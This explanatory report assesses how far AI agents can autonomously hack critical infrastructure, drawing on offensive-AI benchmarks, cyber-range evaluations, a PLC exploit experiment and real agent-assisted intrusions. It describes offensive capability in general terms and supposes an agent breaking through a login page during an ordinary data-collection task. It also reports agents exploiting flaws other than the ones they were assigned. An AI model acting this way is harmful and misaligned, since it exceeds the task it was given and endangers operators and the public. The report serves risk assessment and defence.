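# Can AI systems autonomously hack critical infrastructure? Traffic control, rail signalling and banking

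## What an attack on infrastructure involves

AI agents can now do much of the work of breaking into an infrastructure operator's systems without human help. In November 2026, Swiss and American authorities confirmed break-ins that involved such agents. There is much less evidence that an agent can then stop trains, disrupt traffic signals or empty bank accounts on its own.

An AI agent is a language model that is given a goal and tools, such as a command line, and acts over many steps without a person choosing each one. Critical infrastructure means the services a country cannot easily do without, including power, water, transport, hospitals and banking.

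### An operator and its networks

Harbour Transit is an invented company that runs a tram line and the traffic signals along it. Its headquarters staff use an office network for email, payroll, rosters and ticket sales. Dispatchers in a control centre across town watch where the trams are and what each signal is showing. Small computers in metal cabinets along the track and at the road junctions switch the signals.

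The office network is information technology (IT). The control centre and the cabinets are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. A typical cabinet holds a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, motors or signals. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a rail example in its 2023 guide to OT security, in which a central system regularly collects the status of trains, signals, traction power and ticket machines. The system passes on the dispatchers' orders and issues some commands automatically, such as stopping a train before it enters a flooded section. A bank has little OT of this kind. Its nearest equivalent to the signal cabinet is the payment system, where a command moves money.

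OT stays in service longer than office IT and is harder to take offline for updates. An office computer lasts three to five years and can restart for an update with little planning. NIST puts the usual life of OT components at 10 to 15 years, with some systems passing 20, and operators have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Harbour Transit may well depend on controllers that cannot run antivirus software and whose maker stopped issuing fixes long ago.

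A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. Examples include a bug in a ticketing website and a controller that still has its factory password. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not know about, so no fix exists yet.

The main structural defence is segmentation, which means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. Harbour Transit might put a firewall between the offices and the control centre, issue separate passwords for each, and route all traffic between them through an intermediate zone. Real networks are often less strictly divided. In one of NIST's illustrative layouts, the corporate network can reach every control centre, and engineers can connect to field sites remotely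 to make repairs.

### The stages of an attack

*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in attack and defence, divides an attack into the stages before, during and after the break-in. An attack on infrastructure needs a finer division, because much of the difficulty can come after the break-in.

An attack starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds out which of Harbour Transit's machines can be reached from the internet, which suppliers it uses and what information its staff have left in public. This work is tedious, but agents are cheap to run, which makes more targets worth the effort. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues this in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), an article on agentic offensive frameworks, which are software packages that connect a language model to hacking tools. Skilled attackers used to be scarce,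 so they concentrated on valuable targets and everyone else faced crude automated scanning. An agent can search anybody's forgotten web addresses and old code.

Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey of industrial operators by the SANS Institute, a security training body. In the survey, 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as a way into industrial networks, up from 33% a year earlier. The figures are self-reported and do not distinguish AI agents from other attackers.

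An attack begins with a foothold, which is access to one machine or one working account. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) traced 88% of incidents at large organisations to attackers exploiting public-facing applications, sending deceptive messages, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote-access services. AI agents mostly take the easy options too. The NCSC's November guidance, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, points to leaked or default credentials, configuration mistakes and weak interfaces between programs. An attacker can get into Harbour Transit without a zero-day if a test server from 2019 is still online with its original password.

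From the foothold the attacker goes on to other machines in the same network, which is lateral movement. Passwords stored on one computer open the next, until some account turns up with an administrator's rights. This can go quickly. The FBI issued an alert on November 13, 2026 about ARTEX, an open-source framework, and described intrusions that reached privileged access in under three hours, according to Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks*. (Fastly sells defences against such attacks.)

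Where segmentation works, reaching the control system is a separate problem. The attacker needs something that connects to both networks, such as an engineer's laptop, a supplier's maintenance link or a USB drive carrying updates. In the SANS survey, 24% named removable media as an entry point, up from 15%. Operators are also adding new connections themselves. Of the AI systems already running in their industrial operations, 26% can write data or commands back to the control system, and respondents did not know whether another 26% can. At a bank, the attacker must get from the staff network to the payment system, and to an account authorised to approve transfers.

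To produce a specific effect, an attacker who can send commands to a PLC still has to know which ones to send, what equipment the PLC controls and how the safety equipment will react. According to HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*, the head of the industrial security company Dragos told a November press briefing that, until about 2021, infrastructure differed so much between countries and industries that attackers had to build each physically destructive attack separately. Cruder attacks, such as switching a controller off or wiping the server behind the dispatchers' screens, require no understanding of trams. Signalling is normally fail-safe, which limits the consequences of an attack because a fault puts the system in a safe state, such as all signals at red.

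Staying undetected matters from the start of an attack, though most lists put it last. A spy, or a saboteur waiting for a particular day, must go unnoticed for weeks, while an extortionist may need only an afternoon. Help Net Security reports that current frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed, so they are likely to run into decoy machines and tripwires. Detection helps defenders only if they can respond in time. Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline still takes an hour.

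### Degrees of autonomy

Researchers have proposed several scales for autonomy. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars. Its scale runs from Level 0, with no tools, to Level 5, where AI handles every security task in all conditions, and the paper treats Level 5 as an aspiration. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a similar scale, from AI as a tool to AI as a fully autonomous agent, and notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. The useful question for attacks on infrastructure is which tasks a person still does.

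At the lowest degree of autonomy, the model advises. It explains a weakness or writes code, and a person decides whether and where to run it. A US government warning of August 2026 seems to describe this kind of use. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks on critical infrastructure technology*, reported that unidentified attackers were preparing to attack Siemens PLCs with AI-written exploit scripts disguised as monitoring tools.

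A model that executes under direction runs commands and reads the results, while a person chooses what to try next. The attack on a Mexican water utility in January 2026 seems to be an example, although the exact division of labour is hard to judge from outside. The attackers entered the office network and then used Claude, Anthropic's model, to survey it. HeadTopics reports that Claude picked out a device with a link to the water controls and a password-only login screen.

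In the next case, a person gives the agent only a goal. An ARTEX operator types in a target and an objective in plain language, and the framework plans the work, combines vulnerabilities and retries when blocked. A person still chooses the victim and pays for the computing, but does not need to know how to do any of the steps.

Finally, an agent may attack without being asked. Suppose someone tells an agent to collect timetable data from Harbour Transit, and the agent breaks through a login page to get it. This takes the same skill as an intended attack, but it results from how the agent pursues an ordinary task, so threatening hackers with prison would not prevent it.

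An AI system can also run without supervision and still fail. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) examined 47 offensive systems and found that most operated largely without human approval. Their main failures were bad planning and losing track of earlier context. The degree of autonomy can also change during an attack. An agent might get through the office systems alone, then hand over to a human engineer who understands signals.

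### What each kind of evidence can show

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag task. Evaluators hide a short string of text on a vulnerable server, and the agent passes if it returns the string. The format is popular because grading is automatic. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on testing at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Ghanem (2025) listed common limits of these tasks. Most use only a handful of Linux servers that can all reach one another, with few false trails and nobody watching for intruders. A pass is good evidence that the agent has a particular skill, but weak evidence that it could find its way around Harbour Transit.

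Benchmarks of real flaws test agents on software that people use, in a version with a known vulnerability. The agent has to find the flaw or write an exploit for it. Nobody planted these flaws as puzzles, so success is better evidence of how an agent would perform on real code. But the evaluators already know there is a flaw to find, and an older flaw may have appeared in the model's training data.

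A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks. It can have several operating systems, firewalls between its parts and working intrusion monitors. Ghanem suggested adding an imitation PLC to test whether the agent can affect it. One range in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains nine flags that together make up a multi-step attack, and it provides the best laboratory evidence on lateral movement. However, the ranges Ghanem described gave the agent initial access, so they could not measure whether it could break in by itself.

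All these scores depend on the setup. Evaluators measure an agent's computation in tokens, the units of text a model reads or writes. AISI found that with better software around it, a model could match an earlier score using about 13% of the tokens. Scores also depend on whether the model still has its safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to block misuse. A failed test shows only that the model failed in one setup, and a more determined attacker might do better with the same model.

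Some studies test only whether AI can plan an attack. The security company Frenos ran 16,980 tests on ten models, and the three best commercial ones produced workable plans against water and power systems in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run outside its maker's control, did so in 36.2%. Frenos supplied the information about the targets, and some plans skipped essential steps or assumed access the attacker did not have. The company stressed that it had not shown AI choosing targets or carrying out attacks without human direction.

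Only live incidents prove that real defences failed. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, confirms "numerous incidents" at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations, but does not say how many or describe the damage. It also states that the frameworks have changed the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques. Investigators work from traces, which may not show how often a person stepped in. Incident reports also miss successful attacks that nobody detected.

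Official summaries also lag behind events. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the NCSC's annual review found that AI use in real attacks had not enabled any new class of attack, but the review covers only the year to August 31, 2026. The agency has seen a sharp rise in AI-driven attacks since September, according to *ИИ-агенты взломали критическую инфраструктуру Швейцарии* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

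### Access, control and harm

Headlines about hacked infrastructure do not distinguish between three very different outcomes. An attacker with access to Harbour Transit's office systems can read its email, copy passenger records or lock up the payroll. An attacker with control of equipment can set signals, run pumps or direct payments. Lasting harm to the public means injuries, days without a service, or money that customers never get back.

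The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reported five attacks that used AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against infrastructure operators. Gaining that initial access is serious, but the iXBT report adds that no serious disruption followed. In the Mexican case, the attackers had access to the office network and had found a promising login page, but Yeni Şafak reports that they failed to breach the operational controls.

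Human attackers have got further. *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs* (Edwards, 2026) describes Iran-affiliated groups that disrupted controllers in several US sectors, causing operational disruption and financial losses. The harm to the public depends on more than whether an attacker controls equipment. If Harbour Transit's signals all go to red, the trams stop, but staff may have them moving again by evening. A bank that spots a fraudulent transfer within the hour may get the money back. But an attacker who encrypts the crew rosters could keep the trams in the depot for a week without touching the signals.

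## Finding flaws and writing exploits

AI agents can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working exploits for them. Most of the evidence comes from browsers, operating systems and web software whose source code anyone can read. Few tests have used industrial equipment, and in the most detailed one the agent needed a lot of help from a human expert.

### From a crash to control

Suppose the program behind Harbour Transit's ticket website reserves memory for a 40-character station name, then copies in whatever a visitor types. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory and crashes the program, which briefly takes the site down. But an attacker who controls what spills over and where it lands may be able to make the server run commands of their choice.

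An agent hunting for such a flaw first reads the source code, if the maker publishes it. Otherwise it runs the compiled program through a disassembler, which turns machine code back into a list of instructions. It looks for code that seems to check its input too little, guesses what input would break it, and runs a test. Most guesses are wrong, so the agent reads the error message, revises the guess and tries again. Human researchers work the same way, but one person can run many agents at once.

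Getting from a crash to control is usually the harder part. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits the process into 16 steps, using flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The agent has to reach the faulty lines and trigger the fault. It then gains some control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a fenced-off region meant to contain the damage, extends that control beyond the sandbox, and finally runs its own code. In its successful runs, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, typically controlled memory inside the sandbox by turn 60 (a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool). It finished between turns 110 and 200.

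*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) describes one such exploit in detail. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 started from a five-line script that crashed only a special debugging version of V8, while the ordinary version reported an error. The agent worked out the bug behind the crash and found a variant of the script that let it read memory it should not have seen. After trying and failing to open the secret file directly, it went back to gaining more control over memory until it could run a command. When the researchers switched V8's usual protections back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer do this.

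### Tests on known flaws

In 2024, Fang and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 known flaws, and it exploited 87% of them. ExploitGym, a much larger and harder test, contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. For each one, the agent received the source code, a description and an input that triggered the flaw, but not the fix. The agent had two hours to read a secret that only unauthorised code could reach. A second AI system then checked that the agent had used the intended flaw.

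Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 120, and GPT-5.4 produced 54. No other model produced more than 15. Wang and colleagues ran these tests without the developers' safety filters and with the target software's standard protections turned off. One such protection moves a program to an unpredictable place in memory, so an attacker cannot know where anything is. The researchers then repeated the successful attempts with those protections on.

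| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

*Working exploits in ExploitGym, with standard protections off and then on.*

Decades-old protections therefore still stopped most of the agents' exploits. However, the totals understate what the agents could do for an attacker, who could use any flaw, because they count only exploits of the assigned one. GPT-5.5 captured the secret 210 times, but 90 of those did not count because it had used a different flaw. Usually the agent had noticed an easier flaw nearby, but occasionally it decided that it could not exploit the assigned one and looked elsewhere in the program.

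More time also helped Mythos Preview. Given six hours instead of two, it was still adding exploits near the end, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 stopped at about 15 within the first half hour.

Later scores are higher, though hard to compare. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports June 2026 ExploitGym scores of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for approved defenders, and 25.95% for plain GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's earlier result of 120 out of 898 is 13%, so OpenAI probably gave the model more time or counted successes differently.

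The change on ExploitBench is clearer. Lee and Brumley left V8's normal protections on, but showed the agent the fix for each flaw, which reveals where the flaw is. In May 2026, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 flaws to run its own code. Of the eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 did this, on one flaw and only when it used OpenAI's own agent software. By September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

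OpenAI suspected that material about the older flaws had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit.

### Searching real products

An attacker looking at a new product does not know where its flaws are, or whether it has any worth finding. Irregular, a company that tests the offensive skills of AI models, built its FrontierCyber suite to reproduce that situation. The 226 challenges use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared ways in. Each sets a goal that the evaluators can check. Some may require finding a new vulnerability, while others can be solved with a known one in a realistic configuration.

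According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard. The difficulty levels were Irregular's predictions, and evidently rough ones, since Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

Astra found several zero-days during these tests. One, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Another was in a common browser's JavaScript engine, though Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attack would have needed a second flaw to escape it. Astra also reverse-engineered the relevant software on an up-to-date mobile device and found a way for an app with permission only to read text messages to change or delete them.

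Irregular ran two other suites. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whole attacks with many stages, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol. Astra also solved 20 of 22 shorter exercises at least once. It barely improved on Sol in the exercises in evading detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%.

These searches can be very cheap. In July 2026 Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way into WordPress, the website software. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) puts the cost at $25. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running commands on someone else's machine.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that the attack worked on a standard installation without a login. The $25 doesn't include runs that find nothing, or the time of a researcher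 who can tell which results to believe.

AI models that search for flaws also raise false alarms. The security company Forescout asked eight models to find serious flaws in OpenNDS, software that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. It used a version with a flaw its researchers already knew about and gave each model five attempts. Only three models found a genuine flaw in any attempt, and all eight reported at least one that did not exist or that nobody could exploit. Forescout then ran a specialised agent framework on the latest version. The framework raised 72 alerts and discarded 66 by itself. Another agent tested the remaining six against a working copy of the software and found that two were real. In total, Forescout found four new vulnerabilities in OpenNDS, including one that its own researchers had missed when they reviewed the code by hand.

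Forescout runs a similar test every year, so its results also show how quickly models are improving. In 2025, 55% of the models it tested failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to write an exploit. In 2026, all eight models passed the research tasks, and four wrote a simple exploit without help. Two of those four, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, also solved a harder exploit task. These tasks are practice exercises with small programs, and Kimi K2.5 made no progress on OpenNDS.

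### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI has a policy for judging dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, and "Critical" is a threshold in it. A model can meet the cybersecurity threshold in either of two ways:

- It can find zero-days of every severity and develop working exploits for them, in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

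A hardened system has layers of protection, so a single flaw is rarely enough to compromise it. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at this level. OpenAI cites the V8 results and tests led by its experts on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

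Irregular tested the same model and concluded that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." The apparent contradiction with OpenAI's assessment comes mostly from differences in wording and test conditions. OpenAI's threshold requires success against many hardened systems, so a model can meet it even if some systems resist its attacks. Irregular's conclusion is about the best-protected targets it tested. The conditions probably also mattered, because OpenAI describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access" in expert-led assessments, while Irregular scored it on a fixed list of challenges.

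OpenAI's position is open to some doubt. One browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems, and because experts led the test, it is hard to tell how much the model did on its own. OpenAI may also have preferred to apply the label early because it brings stricter safeguards. The disagreement matters less for infrastructure, because a current browser is one of the hardest targets to hack and a signal cabinet that still has its factory password is far easier.

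### The PHP flaws

The best-known flaws that researchers have found with AI are in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. When PHP ran out of memory partway through a request, it could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use the two flaws, which the researchers named PHP2Shell, to run code on a web server without logging in (Help Net Security, *PHP2Shell*, 2026).

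According to Infobae's *Una inteligencia artificial encontró en dos días cómo explotar una falla* (2026), the security researcher Stefan Esser warned about the underlying weakness in July 2004. PHP's maintainers made a partial fix in 2020 and left a similar problem open in 2024. Nobody had worked out how to attack the weakness, because the server had to run out of memory at exactly the right moment, and finding that moment took slow, repetitive trial and error.

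Calif, a small security company, began examining PHP with GPT-5.6 Sol on July 30, 2026. By August 1 its researcher Ryan Austin had several possible attacks, according to the company's timeline in OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje*. Two weeks later PHP's maintainers confirmed that Calif's demonstration worked.

The security company Wiz found the problem separately and by accident. Its researcher Sagi Tzadik had asked an agent to check whether a weakness in WordPress also affected Drupal, another website system. Eight hours later, according to UA.News' *AI finds longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, the agent reported that it had failed on Drupal but had found a problem in PHP itself. Tzadik at first assumed the model was wrong. Wiz's staff then spent several days understanding and reproducing the flaw.

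How much of this was the AI's work is disputed. Tzadik, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, said the bug had survived because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Austin cautioned that no model finds every bug with simple prompts, and Calif's exploits depended partly on human expertise. The Wiz agent found the flaw without anyone pointing to it, which is the closest the case comes to autonomous discovery, but people chose the project and checked the result.

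A working exploit also depends on the exact version and build of PHP, so it has to be adapted to each target. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* describes a security company's test of this adaptation, in which a researcher gave five models the same working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a server running MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The open-weight GLM 5.3 got code running on a local copy but still could not break into the server itself after more than 20 hours. Two other open models never completed the first step. PHP's maintainers issued emergency fixes on October 21.

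Some infrastructure equipment also uses PHP. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, pointed out in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that PHP runs the web interfaces of many network appliances and embedded devices, as well as internal tools. Harbour Transit could update PHP on its ticket website and still have the old version in a forgotten piece of network equipment at a tram stop.

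### Signalling, traffic and banking products

Much of the software that an operator or a bank exposes to the internet is ordinary, and the results above apply to it almost directly. A customer website, for example, may use PHP, an open-source database and Linux servers. Signal controllers, railway equipment and banks' older core systems are different because their makers keep the source code private, and outsiders may never see a copy of the product.

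Private source code hinders agents, but they can partly work around it. Astra found the text-message flaw by taking apart software on the device. Forescout's similar experiment on a PLC is probably the most informative public test on industrial equipment. The researchers already had an exploit for a known flaw in one PLC. They gave Claude that exploit, along with the firmware (the built-in software) and a physical unit of a similar model from the same maker, and asked it to adapt the exploit to that model. Claude had no source code and no debugger to show what was happening inside the device.

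Claude crashed the PLC, but making it run chosen code took far longer. Claude followed false leads and spent time on unrelated parts of the firmware. Forescout switched to a stronger version of Claude, told it to ask for help when unsure and showed it where the flaw was. The final stage took eight and a half hours, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees. After that, Claude took only 12 minutes to produce two working programs for the PLC to run. Forescout then asked it to extend the attack to control the PLC remotely. One of Claude's attempts wrote to the wrong part of memory and destroyed the PLC.

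Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the initial job faster and more cheaply without AI. But the experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 produced only 15 exploits in ExploitGym, against 157 for Mythos Preview. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do with the same PLC. Repeating the experiment with one of those models would be more useful for judging the risk to OT than another browser benchmark.

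The broken PLC points to a problem that a better model does not remove. Agents make progress by failing many times, and in ExploitGym they could reset the target at any time. To practise on signalling equipment, an attacker has to buy it or build a realistic imitation. Used traffic controllers may be obtainable, but a railway's signalling installation is much harder to copy because it is configured for that railway's track layout. Practising on Harbour Transit's live cabinets would crash them repeatedly, and the dispatchers would notice. A well-funded state can buy or build practice equipment more easily than a criminal with a subscription to an AI model.

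Old code, however, tends to help the attacker. The protections that stopped most of the ExploitGym exploits are standard on modern servers, but small controllers installed 15 years ago often lack them. Old code has also not necessarily been checked thoroughly. The PHP weakness lasted 22 years in one of the most widely used programs in the world, and far fewer people have examined the code in a tram company's signal controller.

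There are few public examples of AI finding new flaws in industrial products. While studying the PLC firmware, Claude flagged a second possible flaw, and Forescout's manual review suggested that it might be previously unknown. In April 2026, Forescout (2026) also announced 22 new vulnerabilities in serial-to-IP converters, which utilities widely use to connect old equipment to modern networks. The company stressed that this work had depended heavily on human expertise. Examples may be scarce partly because researchers have looked mostly at open-source projects, which are easier to obtain and write about.

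An attacker may not need a new flaw. In 2022 Forescout published 56 weaknesses in OT products, which Tenable, another security company, summarised at the time. Forescout called them "insecure by design" because they came from how the makers had built the products, for example without a proper check on who is sending commands. Several well-known attacks on OT have used the same protocols that engineers use to program the controllers. If a controller lacks that check, a new exploit adds little for an attacker who can already reach it over the network.

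## Breaking into and moving through a network

An exploit usually gives an attacker one machine. To get from Harbour Transit's ticket website to the dispatchers' screens, an agent has to complete a long series of steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. Until April 2026, no model had finished a full simulated attack of this kind in tests by Britain's AISI. By December, two models were reliably getting through a much better protected network, although it had no human defenders.

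### Why long attacks fail

Suppose an agent has taken over the web server. It searches the server's files and finds a password for the customer database. The database machine also runs a backup program, whose account can log in to a file server in the offices. That file server holds an old script containing an administrator's password. At each step the agent has to spot the useful item among thousands of others, work out where it might be valid, and get the next login to work.

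Small failure rates compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack needs 32 steps, the agent completes each one 97% of the time, and a single failure ends the attempt. If success at one step does not change the odds at another, the chance of completing all 32 is 0.97³², or about 38%. An agent that completes each step 90% of the time would finish only about 3% of its attacks.

Being able to notice a mistake and try again raises an agent's chance of success more than a small gain in skill does. If the agent that succeeds at each step 97% of the time can retry each failed step once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of the time. Its chance of finishing the attack rises from 38% to about 97%. An agent that succeeded at each step 98% of the time but could not retry would finish about 52% of its attacks.

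Real steps are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. An agent that does not recognise a certain kind of weakness will probably miss it again on a retry. Mistakes can also cause later failures, for example if the agent crashes the file server or locks the account it needs. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes this pattern in AI models, which often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or fix errors they caused.

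One successful step can also make later ones easier. An administrator's password, for example, may make the next ten steps trivial. Most networks also have more than one route, so a failed step need not end the attack. An agent can benefit from somebody else's work as well. In tests for RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on the same system.

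Retrying is also risky if someone is monitoring the network, because each attempt may set off an alarm. If a defender had a 5% chance of noticing and cutting off the agent at each of the 32 steps, the agent would finish only about 19% of the time, even if it never failed a step. Extra attempts would lower that figure further.

### The Last Ones

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test whether agents can complete a long attack. It simulates a small company's network, and the attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, and the designers planted a series of weaknesses that leads to full control.

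AISI has tested models as old as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on this range, and none finished it before Anthropic's Mythos Preview did in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6. The three full runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 completed steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each, a little past the halfway point.

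Token budgets affect these results. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and it was still making progress near the limit. GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 had only 10 million, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of newer models. Providing a bigger budget takes no skill, and an attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

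OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range, but reports differ on how often it did so. It finished in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first evaluation, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. The May post also reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing all 32 steps, according to The Decoder.

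This was harder to predict from scores on single tasks. On AISI's expert-level tasks, Digital Watch reports average pass rates of 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 never finished The Last Ones in ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it at least twice. That difference is consistent with the arithmetic above, where a moderate improvement at each step can produce a large improvement over a whole attack.

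The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects, because it had no defenders and little defensive software, and agents were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but that the test could not show how it would perform against well-defended ones.

### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but ten attempts are too few to measure the rate precisely. If the true rate were 7%, the model would still succeed three or more times in about 1 in 40 sets of ten attempts. It would succeed three times or fewer about as rarely if the true rate were 65%. Statisticians conventionally treat rates between 7% and 65% as compatible with the result, and call this range a 95% confidence interval.

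| Model and range | Full completions | True rates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, first evaluation | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, May update | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
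| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

*Completed attacks on two AISI ranges, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.*

The two scores for GPT-5.5 therefore do not conflict, and they don't show whether it improved. Even the rise from 3 to 6 for Mythos Preview could be luck. If both checkpoints were equally good and finished 45% of their attempts, a gap of three or more would occur about one time in four. The newer checkpoint also completed the industrial range, which the earlier one had failed to do, and this is better evidence that it had improved.

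For an operator, the uncertainty is less comforting than it looks. An attacker whose agent fails can start again, provided nobody has noticed. An agent with a true success rate of 7% would get through at least once in ten attempts about half the time, and one with a rate of 30% would do so about 97% of the time. (This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is again only roughly true.)

### Cyber time horizons

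AISI also tracks progress using a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need, though the model may be much faster or slower. To calculate the time horizon, AISI gives each model a set of self-contained tasks, such as taking apart a program or breaking into a website, and plots its success rate against task length. Success usually falls as tasks get longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

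In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, which AISI belongs to, publicised that figure in December in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI's estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. At that rate, the time horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold at the earlier rate.

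AISI tested whether the faster trend depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, and the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Other parts of AISI's method are weaker, because it timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer.

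Those six tasks soon became too easy. Mythos Preview completed all of them every time within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. To find where a model's success rate drops to 80%, evaluators need tasks that it sometimes fails, and the longest task in the set was 12 hours. AISI could tell that both models were well above the earlier trend, but not how far above it, or whether a faster trend had begun.

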